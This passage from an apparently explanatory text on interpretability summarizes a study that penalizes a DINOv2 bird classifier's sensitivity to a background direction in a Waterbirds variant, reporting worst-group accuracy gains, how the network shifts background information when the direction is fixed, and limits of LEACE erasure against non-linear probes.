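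In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence about DINOv2. They built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds in which the background always matches the bird, so either is enough to predict the label. Training the whole network in the ordinary way, with a three-layer head on the class token, gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6 per cent.

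The researchers specified what the network should not use by adding a penalty to the training loss. They first estimated a background direction v from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water, by averaging the difference between the two image vectors. The simplest version of the penalty uses the gradient of the class score s with respect to the image vector z:

L = task loss + λ · E[(∇s(z) · v)²]

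The term in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear head with weights w, the penalty is (w · v)², which is zero when the background direction v lies in the head's null space. The difference of means worked better here than a probe's weights, as we would expect from the earlier example with oblique directions.

Several versions of this penalty raised worst-group accuracy to between 93 and 97.7 per cent. The method needs pictures in which the background varies independently of the bird, but it does not need class labels for the 64 paired birds. With class labels, the same pictures could serve as a small balanced set for refitting the head.

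With the gradient penalty and two versions that add random noise, the classifier stopped relying on the background, but the original direction v still detected the background almost perfectly (an AUROC near 1.0). This is the clearest evidence that the image vector can encode the background without the classifier using it.

The most accurate penalties removed the background information instead. One variant multiplies the sensitivity by the amount of background in the vector, z · v. Training can make this product zero either by changing how the head responds to the background or by making z · v zero. In the second case, the vectors for images with land and water backgrounds moved closer together within each class, and even a new non-linear probe could no longer tell the two backgrounds apart.

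When the researchers kept v fixed throughout training, the network moved the background information to another direction, where the penalty did not apply. To prevent this, they recalculated v from the paired images every 100 training steps. In one test, updating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85 to 95 per cent.

Fel and colleagues also tested methods for erasing the background from the features. One of them, LEACE, changes the features so that their average is the same for land and water, which leaves a linear probe nothing to detect. They applied it after the ninth of DINOv2's twelve blocks while training the whole network. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, close to chance, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98 because the features still varied in different directions for land and water. Within two blocks, later layers had converted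 this difference back into one that linear probes could detect.
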